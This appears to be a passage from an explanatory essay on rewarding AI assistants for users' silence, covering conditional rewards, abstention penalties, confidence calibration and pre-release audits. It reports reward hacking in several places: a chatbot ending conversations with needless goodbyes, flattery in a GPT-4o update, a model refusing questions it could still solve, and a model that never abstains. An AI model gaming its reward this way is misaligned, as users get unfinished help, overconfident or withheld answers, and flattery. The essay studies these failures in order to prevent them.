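| Add the rewards | 1.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Anything, even zero |
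| Pay for silence only if the answer is right | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | Above zero |
| The same, with a penalty of 1 for errors | 1.45 | −1 | 0 | Above 41% |

The condition stops the assistant from earning anything for a convincing error, but making abstaining worthwhile also requires a penalty for errors. A penalty of 1.45 would raise the threshold to 50%.

Developers of search agents already use such conditions. *SAAS* (2026) penalises unnecessary searches only when the final answer is fully correct. *LexiHorizon* (2026) multiplies a bonus for search effort by the accuracy reward, so an answer with no accuracy reward gets no bonus. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends the same remedy when a model exploits a sum of several rewards, and mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's experiments are small, and all three works concern training on tasks with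 checkable answers, not training on users' silence.

Giving wrong answers and missing answers the same score is risky, even when the reward is conditional. In the TruthRL experiment, the model trained this way learned never to abstain. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), where both scored zero, the agent drifted towards giving no answer. Small penalties for skipping a search or an answer fixed this.

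#### Limits on the average error rate

A developer can also set a limit for the assistant as a whole, for example by minimising follow-ups while keeping the error rate below 5%. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general form, in which training improves one main objective while requiring the others to meet minimum standards. The developer subtracts a multiple of the error rate from the reward and increases the multiple whenever the error rate exceeds the limit.

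*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested this idea by choosing among several candidate answers while limiting harmfulness. If the multiple was too low, the chosen answers exceeded the limit, and if it was too high, they lost helpfulness unnecessarily. A calibrated value met the limit with the least loss of helpfulness. Accuracy would be harder to handle this way, because the developer needs a reliable estimate of the error rate. Errors could also be concentrated in one topic while the average stays low. For example, an assistant that is always right about baggage and often wrong about refunds could still have an overall error rate below 5%.

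#### Rewarding honest confidence

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't seem to be enough to make it abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 then-leading models on questions with stated penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models hardly ever abstained, even when refusing every question would have scored better.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one small model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt. For a target *p*, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*p*/(1 − *p*), so at a target of 90% an error scores −9. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds the target.

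An earlier attempt with this reward had failed, and He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO, which divides the differences in reward within a group of answers by their spread. If a group contains only abstentions and errors, this division makes a penalty of 9 equivalent to a penalty of 1. The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets so that large penalties wouldn't destabilise training. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the target. Multiplying these averages suggests that wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10 per 100 questions, while right answers fell from 55 to 41.

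Penalties can also teach a model to refuse everything. Suppose an assistant gets 60% of fare questions right, earning 1 point for each correct answer and losing 4.5 for each error. Answering every question earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −1.2 on average, and refusing every question earns 0. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 82%, but training may go past this and produce a model that always refuses. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically how this can happen. As answers become rare, the model gets little feedback on answering, and the usual pull towards its original behaviour fades too. The average reward still rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Within ten training steps, small models in their tests stopped answering questions they could still solve.

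Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer and state its confidence during training. The finished product can then withhold answers below a chosen level. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model with a suitable reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.27. False confidence therefore costs reward whether or not the user notices.

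On questions that required several pieces of evidence, with some removed by the researchers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On other kinds of questions, the gap was still 0.21, against 0.46 for the other model. Both parts of the reward are necessary. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes a model trained only to state its confidence accurately. Its accuracy was close to zero and it abstained about 94% of the time, because a model can predict its own failure perfectly by never giving an answer.

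An assistant can give an answer and mark the claims it is unsure of, instead of withholding the whole answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to do this and reports fewer hallucinations with no loss of accuracy. The airline's assistant, for example, could explain how to request a refund and say it hasn't confirmed that this fare qualifies.

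All these methods require knowing which answers are right. A developer can train on questions with known answers and add a weak reward from live conversations, but the assistant may still learn to sound sure on live questions that nobody checks. None of these experiments combined an accuracy reward with a reward for users' silence, so how well the combination works is unknown.

### Watching for side effects

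Before releasing a new version, the developer can compare how often it does the things that a reward for silence might discourage or encourage:

| Behaviour | Possible distortion | Harmless reason for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | The assistant guesses what the user means | It understands requests better |
| Stated uncertainty | Warnings disappear but errors don't | It makes fewer errors |
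| Abstentions | It guesses where it used to decline | It has access to new records |
| Farewells | It ends conversations that users hadn't finished | More users said goodbye first |

Some of these checks take little data or effort. In Meta's milder version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0%. Detecting a rise of that size with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 1,300 messages per version, and a keyword search can count the matches. Cursor likewise noticed Composer's needless clarifying questions because it was tracking how often the model edited code.

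When a developer finds a distortion, the simplest response is to reduce the weight of the reward. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the distortion. They saw no repeated goodbyes in the version with the smaller weight.

A list of behaviours covers only what somebody thought to include. Before the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery but had no test for it in its release process. It has since promised to treat problems such as hallucination and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also decided to give more weight to hands-on testers who feel that something is wrong with a model, which may catch problems that aren't on the list.

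Tracking a behaviour is safer than rewarding it. If the assistant were rewarded for stating uncertainty, it could add "I may be wrong" to every answer, and users would learn to ignore the warning. The audit is a better test because reviewers can check whether the warnings appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

### A metric or a reward?

A developer could use silence to monitor the product but not to train it. Meta's results give this approach some support. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained directly on hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The excess goodbyes appeared when Meta trained the chatbot on that score. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to decide on releases only alongside separate checks, including one for factual accuracy. Microsoft likewise uses its Session Success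 Rate only alongside older measures.

Jackson and colleagues argue for training on live feedback because Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. A model trained only in simulation may therefore learn from mistaken assumptions about what people want. This is a strong argument for learning from real users, since simulated users may share the blind spots of the model that plays them, but it is a much weaker argument for rewarding silence. Cursor's most useful signals are the edits programmers keep and the complaints they write, and both are better evidence about an answer than the end of a conversation.

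Using silence as a metric also carries risk, because a company that repeatedly picks the version with the fewest follow-ups is still optimising for silence, only more slowly. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because its usage figures looked good. A fall in follow-ups is a better reason to audit a new version than to release it. Adding silence to the reward is easiest to defend when users can see a mistake within minutes, as when an assistant plays the wrong song, and when a separate accuracy check decides whether the silence counts. For the traveller's question, the airline could learn almost nothing from silence on the day that it couldn't learn from its own fare rules.
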